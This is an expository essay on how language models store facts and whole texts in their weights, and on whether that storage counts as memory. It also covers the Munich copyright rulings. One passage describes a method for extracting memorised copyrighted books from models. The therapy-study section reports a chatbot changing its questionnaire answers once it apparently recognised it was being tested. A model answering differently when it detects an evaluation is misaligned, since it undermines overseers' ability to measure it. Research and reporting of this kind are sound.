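The J-space experiments also suggest that whether a model uses a piece of information may depend on the task. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages whose language was obvious but never named. For a passage in Spanish, they swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French" in the activations for the question. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens during both tasks, but affected the output only when the model was asked for an author.

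In a test on line lengths, Sonnet 4.5 could continue a passage and break its lines at about the right width while no number appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap didn't change where the model broke its lines. The model must have represented the line length in some other form, so the lens can miss facts that a model represents.

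This may help explain the dispute over grids. A model might use a layout to continue a walk but be unable to use it for a new rule, just as Sonnet 4.5 continued a Spanish passage without relying on the word "Spanish" in its J-space. Nobody has applied the J-lens to the grid task, so this is still a guess.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest word directions at each token across a range of layers. The strongest version of this edit reduced accuracy on questions like the one about the spider almost to zero, but barely affected multiple-choice questions or judgements of whether a text was positive. Anthropic's plain-language summary overstates the result when it says that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions". The model did much better on maths problems when it could write out its steps, presumably because it no longer had to keep them all in its activations.

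The lens covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary can express in a single token, and a list containing "key", "coin" and "red" doesn't show which object is in the red box. Propositional probes are better suited to showing that. Most of the evidence on the lens comes from Anthropic's tests of its own closed models, although Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explainer, reproduces a small example on an open model.

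### What the J-space says about experience

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory of consciousness. In this theory, information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems. The Anthropic researchers argue that the J-space has a similar function, because one word direction can affect many kinds of answer. For example, the same swap from "France" to "China" can change a model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. At normal strength, though, swaps like this gave the intended answer in only 76 of 192 trials.

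They don't claim that a language model has the whole structure the theory attributes to the brain. In particular, the theory says signals travel back and forth repeatedly between brain areas, whereas activations in a transformer pass through the layers only once for each token. They take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience, and Hugging Face likewise concludes that the results don't settle the question.

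When researchers suppressed part of the J-space and asked Claude to describe its own stream of consciousness, it used far less of the language of feeling and wrote more mechanically. The same thing happened when they asked it to imagine a person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The edit changed how Claude writes about experience in general, so the result is not evidence that Claude has experiences of its own.

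## How are facts and texts stored in the weights?

A model's record that the key is in the red box exists only in its activations and is gone once the model finishes processing the story. The fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle has to last between conversations, so it must be stored in the weights. Training put it there through many small adjustments, and a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" retrieves it.

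### From training text to weight change

Suppose the sentence "The Space Needle is in Seattle" turns up during training, and the network gives "Seattle" a low probability. Take one table of weights, W, inside one layer. It receives an input x that represents the Space Needle and outputs Wx. Backpropagation works out a correction e, the change to this output that would make "Seattle" more likely. Gradient descent, the simplest training rule, then adjusts the table:

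W ← W + η e xᵀ

Here η is a small step size, and e xᵀ is a table of every number in e multiplied by every number in x. After many such steps, the layer responds to an input x with

Wx = W₀x + η Σ e_t (x_t · x)

where W₀ holds the starting weights and the sum runs over all the training inputs x_t. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) uses this connection to describe any linear layer trained by gradient descent as a memory of its training examples. The layer adds up all its past corrections, and each one counts in proportion to how closely its input resembles the present one.

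For example, the input might be (1, 0) for the Space Needle, (0.8, 0.6) for the restaurant at its top, and (0, 1) for a bridge in Norway. The correction towards Seattle then applies at full strength to the Space Needle, at 80% to the restaurant, and not at all to the bridge. Each repetition of the fact adds another correction in much the same direction, until the network predicts "Seattle" so well that e is close to zero.

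The weights contain only the total of the corrections from all the texts. Developers mostly use refinements of gradient descent that rescale each adjustment, so the formula is an approximation for real chatbots.

### Keys and values

About two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters are in its MLPs, also called feed-forward layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed that each MLP works like a set of paired keys and values. Leaving out constants, its output is

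FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V = Σ f(x·k_i) v_i

Each row k_i of the table K is a key. The network compares each key with the input x, and the function f turns negative results into zero. Each row v_i of V is the corresponding value, a vector that the layer adds to its output in proportion to how well the key matched. If three keys give 2, −1 and 0.5, the output is 2v₁ + 0.5v₃. In the paper's illustration, one key responds to text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value makes "while" more likely as the next word.

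To find out what real keys respond to, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each key, they collected the 25 training passages that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the first layer responded to passages ending in "substitutes", one in the sixth to passages about military bases, and one in the last to passages about television shows.

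The evidence about values is weaker. The researchers converted each value into a ranking of words and checked whether the top word was the one that came next in the training passage that most strongly activated the corresponding key. The words almost never matched in the first ten layers. The match rate rose to only 3.5% in the upper layers, although that is far above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

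A single key and value rarely determine what the model predicts. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of the 4,096 keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every individual value. So a fact such as the Space Needle's location probably isn't stored in a single key and value. Later work still supports the general key-value picture. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that people can interpret these keys and values nearly as well as the features from sparse autoencoders, which are extra networks trained to split activations into readable parts.

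### Tracing the Space Needle

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where in the network this kind of recall happens. Their method, causal tracing, runs each prompt three times.

In the first run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally, and the researchers save all its activations. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about. In the third, they keep the noise but put back the saved activations at one token and one layer. The effect of that location is

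effect = P(Seattle, noise with one state restored) − P(Seattle, noise only)

They averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the output of MLPs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

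From these results, they proposed that as the model reads the last piece of "Space Needle", MLPs in the middle layers add properties of the landmark, including its city, to the residual stream, and that attention in later layers then copies the city to the end of the prompt, where the model uses it to predict the next word.

### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

Tracing measures only activations, so Meng and colleagues tested their account by editing the weights. Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one middle-layer MLP's second table of weights, which holds the values.

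To tell the model that the Space Needle is in Paris, they first find the key k*, the average pattern inside the MLP when the model reads "Space Needle" after various short texts. They then search for a value v* that makes the model answer "Paris" while barely changing its predictions after "Space Needle is a". The last step writes the new pair into the table:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

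Multiplying the new table by k* gives exactly v*. The edit uses the table C, which summarises which keys occur in ordinary text, to disturb other facts as little as possible.

It is hard to edit one fact without disturbing others. If C has no effect and k* has length 1, the edit shifts the output for any other key k by (v* − Wk*)(k*·k). Another Seattle landmark whose key has a similarity of 0.6 to the Space Needle's would get 60% of the shift towards Paris. The researchers therefore checked whether the edited model also gave the new answer to reworded prompts, and whether it still gave the correct locations of other things. The table shows how often GPT-2 XL gave a higher probability to the intended answer than to the alternative.

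| Edit to GPT-2 XL | New fact | New fact, reworded | Neighbouring facts left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Fine-tuning taught the model the new fact but damaged its neighbours, while ROME largely avoided this.

For example, after ROME changed the physicist Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that Curie often collaborated with "a fellow physician", Joseph Lister. It described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy, as it had before the edit.

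ROME changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction. Editing a model to place the Space Needle in Paris doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is". Ordinary training is also one-directional in this way.

### Editing works in the wrong places too

If ROME succeeds because it edits where a fact is stored, it should work best on the layers that tracing identifies for that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, already got right. Tracing identified different layers for different facts, often well outside the range usually edited.

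ROME edits layer 6 of this model by default. Edits at that layer worked slightly less well on facts that tracing placed there, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Edits scored above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain, and the poor result at the last layer may account for much of the 94.7%. But the high scores are themselves a problem for the original argument, because an edit that works at almost any layer can't show where the fact was stored before the edit.

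A likely explanation is that every layer adds to the residual stream, so MLPs at many different depths could each add enough "Paris" to outweigh "Seattle", wherever "Seattle" came from. ROME's success shows that a single MLP can hold a fact, but it is much weaker evidence that training stored the original fact there. Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues (2026) draw a similar distinction in *From Observation to Intervention*, noting that a strong causal effect may reveal one important step in a process spread across the network.

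### How much fits

Researchers can estimate how many facts a network can hold without knowing where it stores them. They measure this capacity in bits, where one bit is enough to answer one yes-or-no question. Picking Seattle from 200 equally likely cities takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks from scratch on biographies of invented people that gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work. They chose these facts at random, so a network could not predict them without having trained on them. Given the number of possible values for each fact, one person's details contain about 48 bits of information, not counting the name.

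Networks trained on each fact 1,000 times, usually in varied wording, stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, storing the facts about one person takes about 24 parameters. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When useless text made up seven-eighths of the training tokens, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20, but marking the useful passages with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

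Networks without any MLPs also stored nearly 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures. Ordinary transformers may keep many of their facts in MLPs, but networks can evidently store facts without them.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured something different. They trained small GPT-style networks on strings of random tokens, which contain no facts and no patterns to learn. A network that has memorised a string predicts its tokens well, so a program can use those predictions to write the string in fewer bits. The saving is the amount memorised:

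memorised bits = bits in the random strings − bits needed with the network's help

Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 11 bits per token, so it contained 704 bits. As the researchers added more strings, the total memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

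| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Morris and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Biographies of invented people | Random strings |
| What they measured | Facts the network can supply | Exact sequences, by how far the network helps compress them |
| Bits per parameter | About 2, or 1 after fewer exposures | About 3.6 |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which estimates the size of closed models from how many facts they know, treats the two results as one range of 2 to 4 bits. That is reasonable for a rough estimate, but the higher number doesn't correct the lower one. A model has to be able to give a fact in answer to differently worded questions, while it only has to continue a random string correctly.

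### Why most training text cannot be in there

Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Their capacity estimate comes from networks of at most 20 million parameters, but if it holds at this size, then

8 billion parameters × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes

28.8 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token

The model could hold one bit for every 520 tokens of its training text, or one yes-or-no answer for each page or so. Morris and colleagues put the training text at about 7 terabytes, which is low for uncompressed text of that length but still nearly 2,000 times what the model could hold.

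The conclusion doesn't depend on the estimate of 3.6 bits. The model takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk, so even if every bit of that file held training text, it would hold less than half a percent of the 7 terabytes.

Morris and colleagues also trained networks on real text and found that, once the data exceeded a network's capacity, it memorised less about individual passages and learned more about general patterns. With enough data and no duplicates, it completed passages from its training set no more often than unseen ones, and it could have predicted the passages it got right without having trained on them.

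We can learn little about a particular book from an average, though. *The Great Gatsby* has 270,870 characters, or about 2.2 million bits at eight bits each. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters would have room for more than 100,000 books of that length, even without compressing them, so it could store some books in full even if it couldn't store them all.

### Why some texts survive word for word

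In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) studied which texts a model memorizes. They gave GPT-Neo models the beginning of a passage from their training data and checked whether the most probable continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly. Most of their tests used a sample with many duplicated passages, so the percentages below don't measure how much of the whole training set the models memorized.

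The models rarely reproduced passages that appeared only a few times in the training data, but the rate of reproduction rose steadily with the number of copies, up to 900. This is to be expected when training adds up many corrections to the weights, because every copy of a passage pushes the weights in the same direction, while corrections from unrelated texts partly cancel out.

Larger models also memorised more. A tenfold increase in size raised the share of passages reproduced by 19 percentage points. GPT-2 models of similar sizes, trained on different data, showed no such growth, so better guessing can't explain the increase. One GPT-2 model completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of about the same size.

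Longer prompts also revealed more memorised text. The 6-billion-parameter model reproduced 33% of the passages when prompted with 50 tokens and 65% when prompted with 450. The weights were the same in both tests, so the shorter prompts failed to reveal some of the text the model had memorised.

Carlini and colleagues also estimated that this model had memorised at least 1% of its 825-gigabyte training set, or about 8 gigabytes of text. At 3.6 bits each, its 6 billion parameters would hold only 2.7 gigabytes. Both figures can be right, because ordinary text compresses well and much of what a model can reproduce is repetitive.

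### Whole books

Copyright cases concern particular works, so an average across a training set is of limited use to a court. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models whose weights anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a collection of pirated books that several of these models had trained on.

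The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each step they took a passage of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. This is the product of each token's probability, so it is normally tiny. Even if the model gave every token a 90% chance, the probability of the whole sequence would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. They counted a passage as extracted if its probability was at least 0.1%.

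By this measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984* almost entirely. With no randomness in how it chose its output, it could generate a nearly perfect copy of *Harry Potter* from only the first few words of the first chapter.

Morris and colleagues warn that producing a text doesn't prove a model memorised it. A clever prompt can make a model output almost anything, and a model that can do arithmetic can correctly answer a sum it has never seen. But when a model reproduces a novel from a few words of prompt, the information must have come from its weights, because the prompt contains far too little information to specify the rest of the book and no general skill would produce J. K. Rowling's exact sentences.

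Commercial chatbots can also store whole books. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports extracting near-verbatim copies of four books from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including *1984* and the same *Harry Potter* book.

### What "stored" meant to a court

On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich ruled on this question in a lawsuit against OpenAI by GEMA, a German music rights society. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, the case concerned the lyrics of nine popular German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the lyrics.

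OpenAI argued that its models don't store specific texts, only statistical patterns from the whole training set, and that users' prompts are responsible for the output. The court noted that prompts as simple as "What are the lyrics to the song [title]?" produced long stretches of the originals. It held that GEMA didn't have to show where in the model the lyrics were, only that the model could generate recognisable lyrics from what it had learned in training.

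That was a practical choice, because tracing is poor at locating even a single fact. The court also held that a text can be "reproduced" in numerical form. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, the court counted the model's parameters as a copy even if they held the lyrics only as probability values. It rejected OpenAI's defense under the European exception for text and data mining, which it read as covering temporary analysis but not lasting copies inside a model.

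OpenAI is appealing. Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026), a radio news item from April, reports the company's argument that the court misunderstood how the models work, because they keep no copies of training data that anyone could simply call up. The technical evidence supports part of this. The weights contain no separate file for "Männer", and the corrections that encode its lyrics are mixed with those from everything else. But a model can still contain a song if it has learned statistical patterns specific enough to determine the lyrics word for word.

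The same court ruled against the AI music company Suno at the end of July 2026 and ordered it to pay damages (Rath, *Klage der Gema*, 2026). The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) says the judges compared Suno's model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also keeps a work recognisable without storing every detail. It adds that this contradicts a British court's ruling in a case between the picture agency Getty and Stability AI.

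The comparison is fair for works that a model can reproduce, but it makes removing them sound too easy, because deleting an MP3 file doesn't affect other songs. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) rate knowledge in a model's internal state as harder to audit and delete than knowledge in external stores. Salehjahromi and colleagues report that nobody has yet shown how to delete one item precisely without changing related knowledge.

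## Is storing information in weights the same as remembering it?

For the Munich court, it was enough that OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics of "Männer". Saying that a model remembers the song claims more. People say they remember facts, poems they can recite and afternoons they can picture, and a model might match them in one of these and fail in the others. Researchers' use of the word "memory" doesn't settle whether models remember. *AI Meets Brain*, a survey by Liang, Li and colleagues (2025), calls whatever training leaves in the weights "parametric memory" and compares it to abstract long-term memory in people.

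The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished semantic from episodic memory in 1972. Knowing that Paris is the capital of France is semantic, while recalling a first trip there is episodic. Tulving later added that episodic recall involves a sense of living through the event again.

Under Tulving's distinction between episodic and semantic memory, the facts in a model's weights look semantic, because training blends adjustments to the weights from many texts. But the distinction sorts memories into kinds and doesn't explain what makes something a memory rather than a lucky guess.

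### A poem and three conditions

The philosophers C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher proposed an answer in "Remembering" (1966). On their account, a person remembers something from the past only if three things are true:

1. Accuracy: the person now represents it correctly, within limits.
2. Experience: the person experienced it at the time.
3. Trace: that experience left a lasting state in the person, and this state helps to produce what the person now says or pictures.

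The trace condition excludes relearning. If a woman forgot a childhood visit to a town and then read about it in her old diary, she could describe the visit accurately, but she would be repeating the diary, not remembering the visit. The account doesn't require people to know that they are remembering. Martin and Deutscher count a painter as remembering a farmyard scene he saw as a child, even though he believes he invented it.

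Now suppose a language model recites Shelley's "Ozymandias" without a mistake. The result depends on what the model is supposed to be remembering.

| Condition | The words of the poem | An occasion of reading it in training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Met, and easy to check | Not met, because the recital contains nothing about any occasion |
| Experience | Met only if processing a text in training counts as experiencing it | The same |
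| Trace | Largely met, because training on the poem changed the weights that now produce it | Doubtful, because the weights combine the effects of many copies |

Martin and Deutscher's trace condition requires a lasting state that preserves the features of what the person experienced. Weights that let a model reproduce a poem word for word arguably meet it.

Experience is the harder condition, because people disagree about whether a network experiences the texts it trains on. Hinton thinks such systems have experiences, while Sloan's comparison of training to inherited DNA implies that training is not part of the model's own past. Whether the model "read" the poem also depends on whether "the model" means the set of weights or the running copy, because the copy that answers a user usually ran for the first time after training had finished.

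A model reciting a text is therefore most like a person who knows a poem by heart but has forgotten learning it. Even this comparison may not hold, depending on what else the model can do with what it has stored.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Someone who remembers reading a sentence can recall it and answer questions about either end of it. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models can do the same with sentences they trained on.

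Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, for example that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, always with the name and the description in the same order. They then used new wordings to ask the model for the description given the name, and for the name given the description.

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse |
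|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |

When a reversed question asked for a name, GPT-3 gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Training it on other facts in both orders didn't help. But with the sentence in the prompt, after three worked examples, GPT-3 reversed it almost every time.

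The simplified rule for weight changes, in which each training step adds η e xᵀ to a table of weights, suggests why. Suppose the training sentence starts with Hawthorne's name. Then x represents Hawthorne, and e is a correction towards "composer of *Abyssal Melodies*". A later question about the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* produces a different input, x′, and the stored correction changes the output by

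η e (x · x′)

If the two inputs have little in common, this is close to zero. Whatever remains pushes the output towards the description, which is already in the question, rather than towards the name. Berglund and colleagues sketch a similar explanation. A training step that rewards the network for predicting the description from the name does not reward it for predicting the name from the description.

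"The Reversal Curse" reports the same pattern for facts about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, which yielded 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given the parent's name, it named the celebrity child for only 33% of those pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name her son. The second test covered only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the first, so the gap is larger than the two percentages suggest. Training to protect people's privacy might explain some of the failures, but Llama-1 models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

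People also find it harder to recall things backward, such as the alphabet, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as a drop to zero.

GPT-3 and GPT-4 are now old models. Later work showed that the problem depends on how a network is trained. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns partly by filling in gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues at Meta trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversals. They also argue that more ordinary text won't remove the problem, because most facts are rare even in trillions of tokens, and a rare fact may appear in only one order.

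How well the chatbots of 2026 do is hard to judge from the outside. A correct answer about Mary Lee Pfeiffer proves little now, because the paper made her a well-known example and many web pages name mother and son in both orders. A chatbot that searches the web or writes out its reasoning can also put the forward sentence into its context window before it answers. For a fair test, researchers need new facts and a model they can train themselves.

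### Putting the document back

In *Latent learning* (2025), Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran such tests on small transformers they trained from scratch. They see the reversal curse as one case of a wider weakness, which they illustrate with a model trained on "Plato taught Aristotle".

| Question | With the sentence in the prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
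| Who did Plato teach? | Correct | Correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | Correct | Usually wrong |

The model can recall the sentence and can reverse a sentence it is reading, which are the abilities the last case requires. But it lacks latent learning, which is learning something that is useless at the time but becomes useful later. The term comes from experiments on rats in the 1920s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but they rushed to the right places when researchers later put them back hungry or thirsty.

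Another experiment, by Lampinen and colleagues, is closer to the case of the poem. They invented 4,096 codes, each a list that replaces 40 symbols with others, and trained a network on the lists and on messages written in the codes. For some codes, certain replacements appeared in the list but never in a message. After training, the network could use these replacements when the list was in its prompt. Without the list in its prompt, it almost always failed to use them, even though it could recite the list.

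The researchers then gave the network a simple form of episodic memory. Before each task, they put a relevant training document into the context window, along with a few irrelevant ones. The network now did very well on both the reversals and the codes. Neither training on more text nor adding only irrelevant documents produced this improvement.

The networks still had to learn how to use the retrieved information. When the researchers removed the training documents that showed a fact together with its reversal, accuracy on new reversals was only about 12%, even with the right document in the prompt. On the codes, accuracy was about 6% after a similar change.

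These results show that retrieval can repair the failures, but the researchers chose the relevant document themselves, so the results don't show that a real system would repair them. Retrieval helped less in a task where an agent had to walk through a maze to an object it had often passed but never had to find. Networks also did better using only their weights when they could infer the answer from related facts. For example, a network that has learned that birds have wings can guess that eagles have them.

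By Martin and Deutscher's standard, a network that answers from a retrieved document is in the same position as the woman with the diary. The agent in one version of the maze task comes closer to remembering, because it received saved internal states from its earlier walks instead of a text about them. Those states are at least traces of the agent's own past.

### Knowledge that no document contained

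*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives good evidence that weights hold more than separate one-way associations, although the reversal curse might suggest otherwise.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements about the distance or direction between known cities and real cities given code names such as "City 50337". A single distance leaves a circle of possible locations, and it usually takes three to fix a point. No document gave enough information to identify a coded city, and none of the known cities was within 2,000 kilometres of it. After about 5,000 examples per coded city, the researchers asked the model which city each one was. It named the correct city, such as Paris, 56% of the time without writing out any reasoning. It could also often pick out the local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries.

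Models could combine other kinds of evidence too. Researchers trained GPT-3.5 models on single coin flips and, in 22 of 24 cases, could use the models' answers to tell a coin that lands heads 80% of the time from one that lands heads 70% of the time. A statistician would need at least 122 flips to tell them apart with 90% confidence. Models trained on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could often write its definition, such as x + 14.

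The models could also work out the input from the output, although their training had never presented the two in that order. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the models avoid the reversal curse here because they had already learned to invert simple functions in earlier training. No comparable skill would let them work out who composed *Abyssal Melodies*.

In these tasks, training on the examples worked better than putting them in the prompt. GPT-3.5 essentially failed to identify the cities when it had up to 200 of the same examples in its prompt and no room to reason in writing. So models can use text in the context window more flexibly when one document contains the answer, while training can be better for combining thousands of small clues. The ability to combine clues through training was unreliable, though, as the models failed on more complicated functions and GPT-3.5 did worse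 than GPT-4.

This makes the weights look more like human semantic memory, which also draws general knowledge from many occasions, but no more like episodic memory. No document said that City 50337 was Paris, so the model could not be recalling having read it.

### Asking what happened, where and when

Huet, Houidi and Rossi (2025), in *Episodic Memories Generation and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models*, built a test around the contents of episodic memory, describing each event by its time, place, participants and what happened. A program drew 200 events at random, and a language model wrote a chapter about each. The resulting book has about 100,000 tokens and can't have been in any tested model's training data.

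A question gives some parts of an event and asks for others, for instance all the dates on which a certain person was at a certain place. Between zero and more than six events may match. The score is F1, which combines precision P, the share of the model's answers that are right, with recall R, the share of the right answers that it gives:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that names two of the four correct dates and no wrong ones has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 score is 0.67. When no event matches, the correct answer is that none does.

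The researchers compared three ways of supplying the information: putting the whole book in the prompt, retrieving the paragraphs most similar to the question, and fine-tuning the model on questions and answers about the book. They tested only GPT-4o-mini in all three ways.

| GPT-4o-mini | No matching event | One | Two | Three to five | Six or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole book in the prompt | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
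| Retrieved paragraphs | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.19 |

Fine-tuning did best on questions about one event and worst on everything else. It scored zero on questions about things that hadn't happened. But the comparison is a harsh test of storing events in weights. The model was trained on the one-event questions themselves, so its score of 0.83 on them mostly measures how well it learned those answers. The training data had no questions whose right answer was "none", which may explain the zero. Fine-tuning on the text of the book might have given a different result.

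A high score on questions with no matching event can also be misleading. OpenAI's o1-mini, with the book in its prompt, scored 0.97 on those questions but 0.05 on questions with one matching event, so it apparently denied almost everything.

GPT-4o, the strongest model with the whole book in its prompt, scored 0.81 when one event matched and 0.53 when six or more did. When asked to list all of a person's dates, places or actions in order, no model found all the right items more than 18% of the time. *Testing Memory Capabilities in Large Language Models* used an easier setting and found that chatbots given the text could tell what order passages from a book came in.

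All the models in Huet's test date from 2024, and better retrieval has since raised scores on it. The system in *Beyond Fact Retrieval* (2025) builds a running record of the people and places in a text. To answer a question, it looks up the people the question mentions, summarises what the record holds about them and passes the best summaries to a language model. It beat earlier retrieval methods by up to 20%.

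Even a perfect score would not establish episodic memory in Tulving's sense. A historian can say who fought whom at Hastings, and on what day, without having been there. When the book is in the prompt, the model can also look up the answers in the text. The test measures whether a system can tell many similar events apart, which episodic memory requires, but not whether any of those events belong to the system's own past.

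### Chatbots that described a childhood

The events that most plausibly count as a model's own past are those of its training. In December 2025, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg reported in *When AI Takes the Couch* that several chatbots talk about their training. The researchers played therapist and asked ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini ordinary therapy questions about their early years, relationships and fears, without supplying a story about training. The chatbots described their first training on text as a chaotic childhood, later training as punishment and safety tests as betrayal. The researchers also gave the chatbots standard psychological questionnaires. Anthropic's Claude repeatedly declined to play the client and said it had no feelings to report.

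A July 2026 revision added 525 sessions to test how stable the stories were. The stories changed little when the researchers removed the earlier conversation. When the researchers forbade words about training, the chatbots used those words 93% less but expressed related ideas in other terms. Similar themes came up in a job performance review.

The emotional content was much less stable. On the GAD-7, a seven-question anxiety scale, the answers matched moderate or severe anxiety in 80% of sessions with a warm therapist and 96% with one who used cognitive therapy. They never did with a neutral therapist or one who kept firm boundaries. Scores also varied with the format of the test. One version of ChatGPT scored 12 out of 21 when given the questions one at a time and 0 when given them all together, apparently because it identified the test.

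Khadangi and colleagues conclude that each model has a stable pattern of describing itself, and they make no claim about consciousness or suffering. Their evidence supports that conclusion, but it is weak evidence that the models recall their training, because a model can produce the same story from texts it has learned from. These include many explanations of how companies train chatbots, fiction about machines that resent their training, and accounts of unhappy childhoods. A model can combine them when a therapist asks about its early years.

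Training helped cause these answers, since it produced the weights. But Martin and Deutscher require the experience itself to have left the trace that the person draws on. People who describe their own birth were present at it, but they are repeating what their parents told them. Consistent answers can't show whether someone is remembering an experience or repeating what others said about it, because people also retell a family story in much the same way each time.

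A better test would be to ask the model about a detail of its training that no text describes but researchers can check, such as which of two invented documents it processed first. Researchers would still need to investigate a correct answer, because recently learned facts may be easier for a model to produce, and it could infer the order from that.

### Does confabulation count as remembering?

In interviews and lectures since 2023, Hinton has argued that a chatbot's false statements make it more like a person. He prefers to call them confabulations, psychologists' term for false memories that a person sincerely reports. In his view, people don't keep recordings of events either. They rebuild an event from the strengths of connections in the brain and fill the gaps with something plausible.

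One of his examples is John Dean, who testified in 1973 about conversations in Richard Nixon's White House without knowing that tapes of them existed. The psychologist Ulric Neisser later compared the testimony with the tapes. Dean got many details of particular conversations wrong but was broadly right about the cover-up.

Hinton's comparison is a good answer to the objection that a model can't remember because it contains no stored copies, since by that standard people couldn't remember either. Some philosophers go further than Hinton needs to. Kourken Michaelian, for example, argues that remembering is a reliable way of imagining the past and doesn't require any trace of the event.

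But similar errors don't show that two systems have the same kind of memory. Dean attended the meetings, and his experience of them shaped what he said, even though he reported the words badly. Some patients with severe amnesia also confabulate, but they do so because they can't recall what happened. A system that confabulates may therefore have episodic memory or lack it.

Salehjahromi and colleagues take the opposite view to Hinton's in their 2026 comparison of brains and language models. They define "lived episodic memory" as memory of personally experienced events and their sensory, spatial, temporal and emotional context, and say that language models lack it. They accept that both people and models can recover fuller information from a partial cue. But they think a person does this by reconstructing an event, whereas a model may produce its answer from learned associations without retrieving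 any episode.

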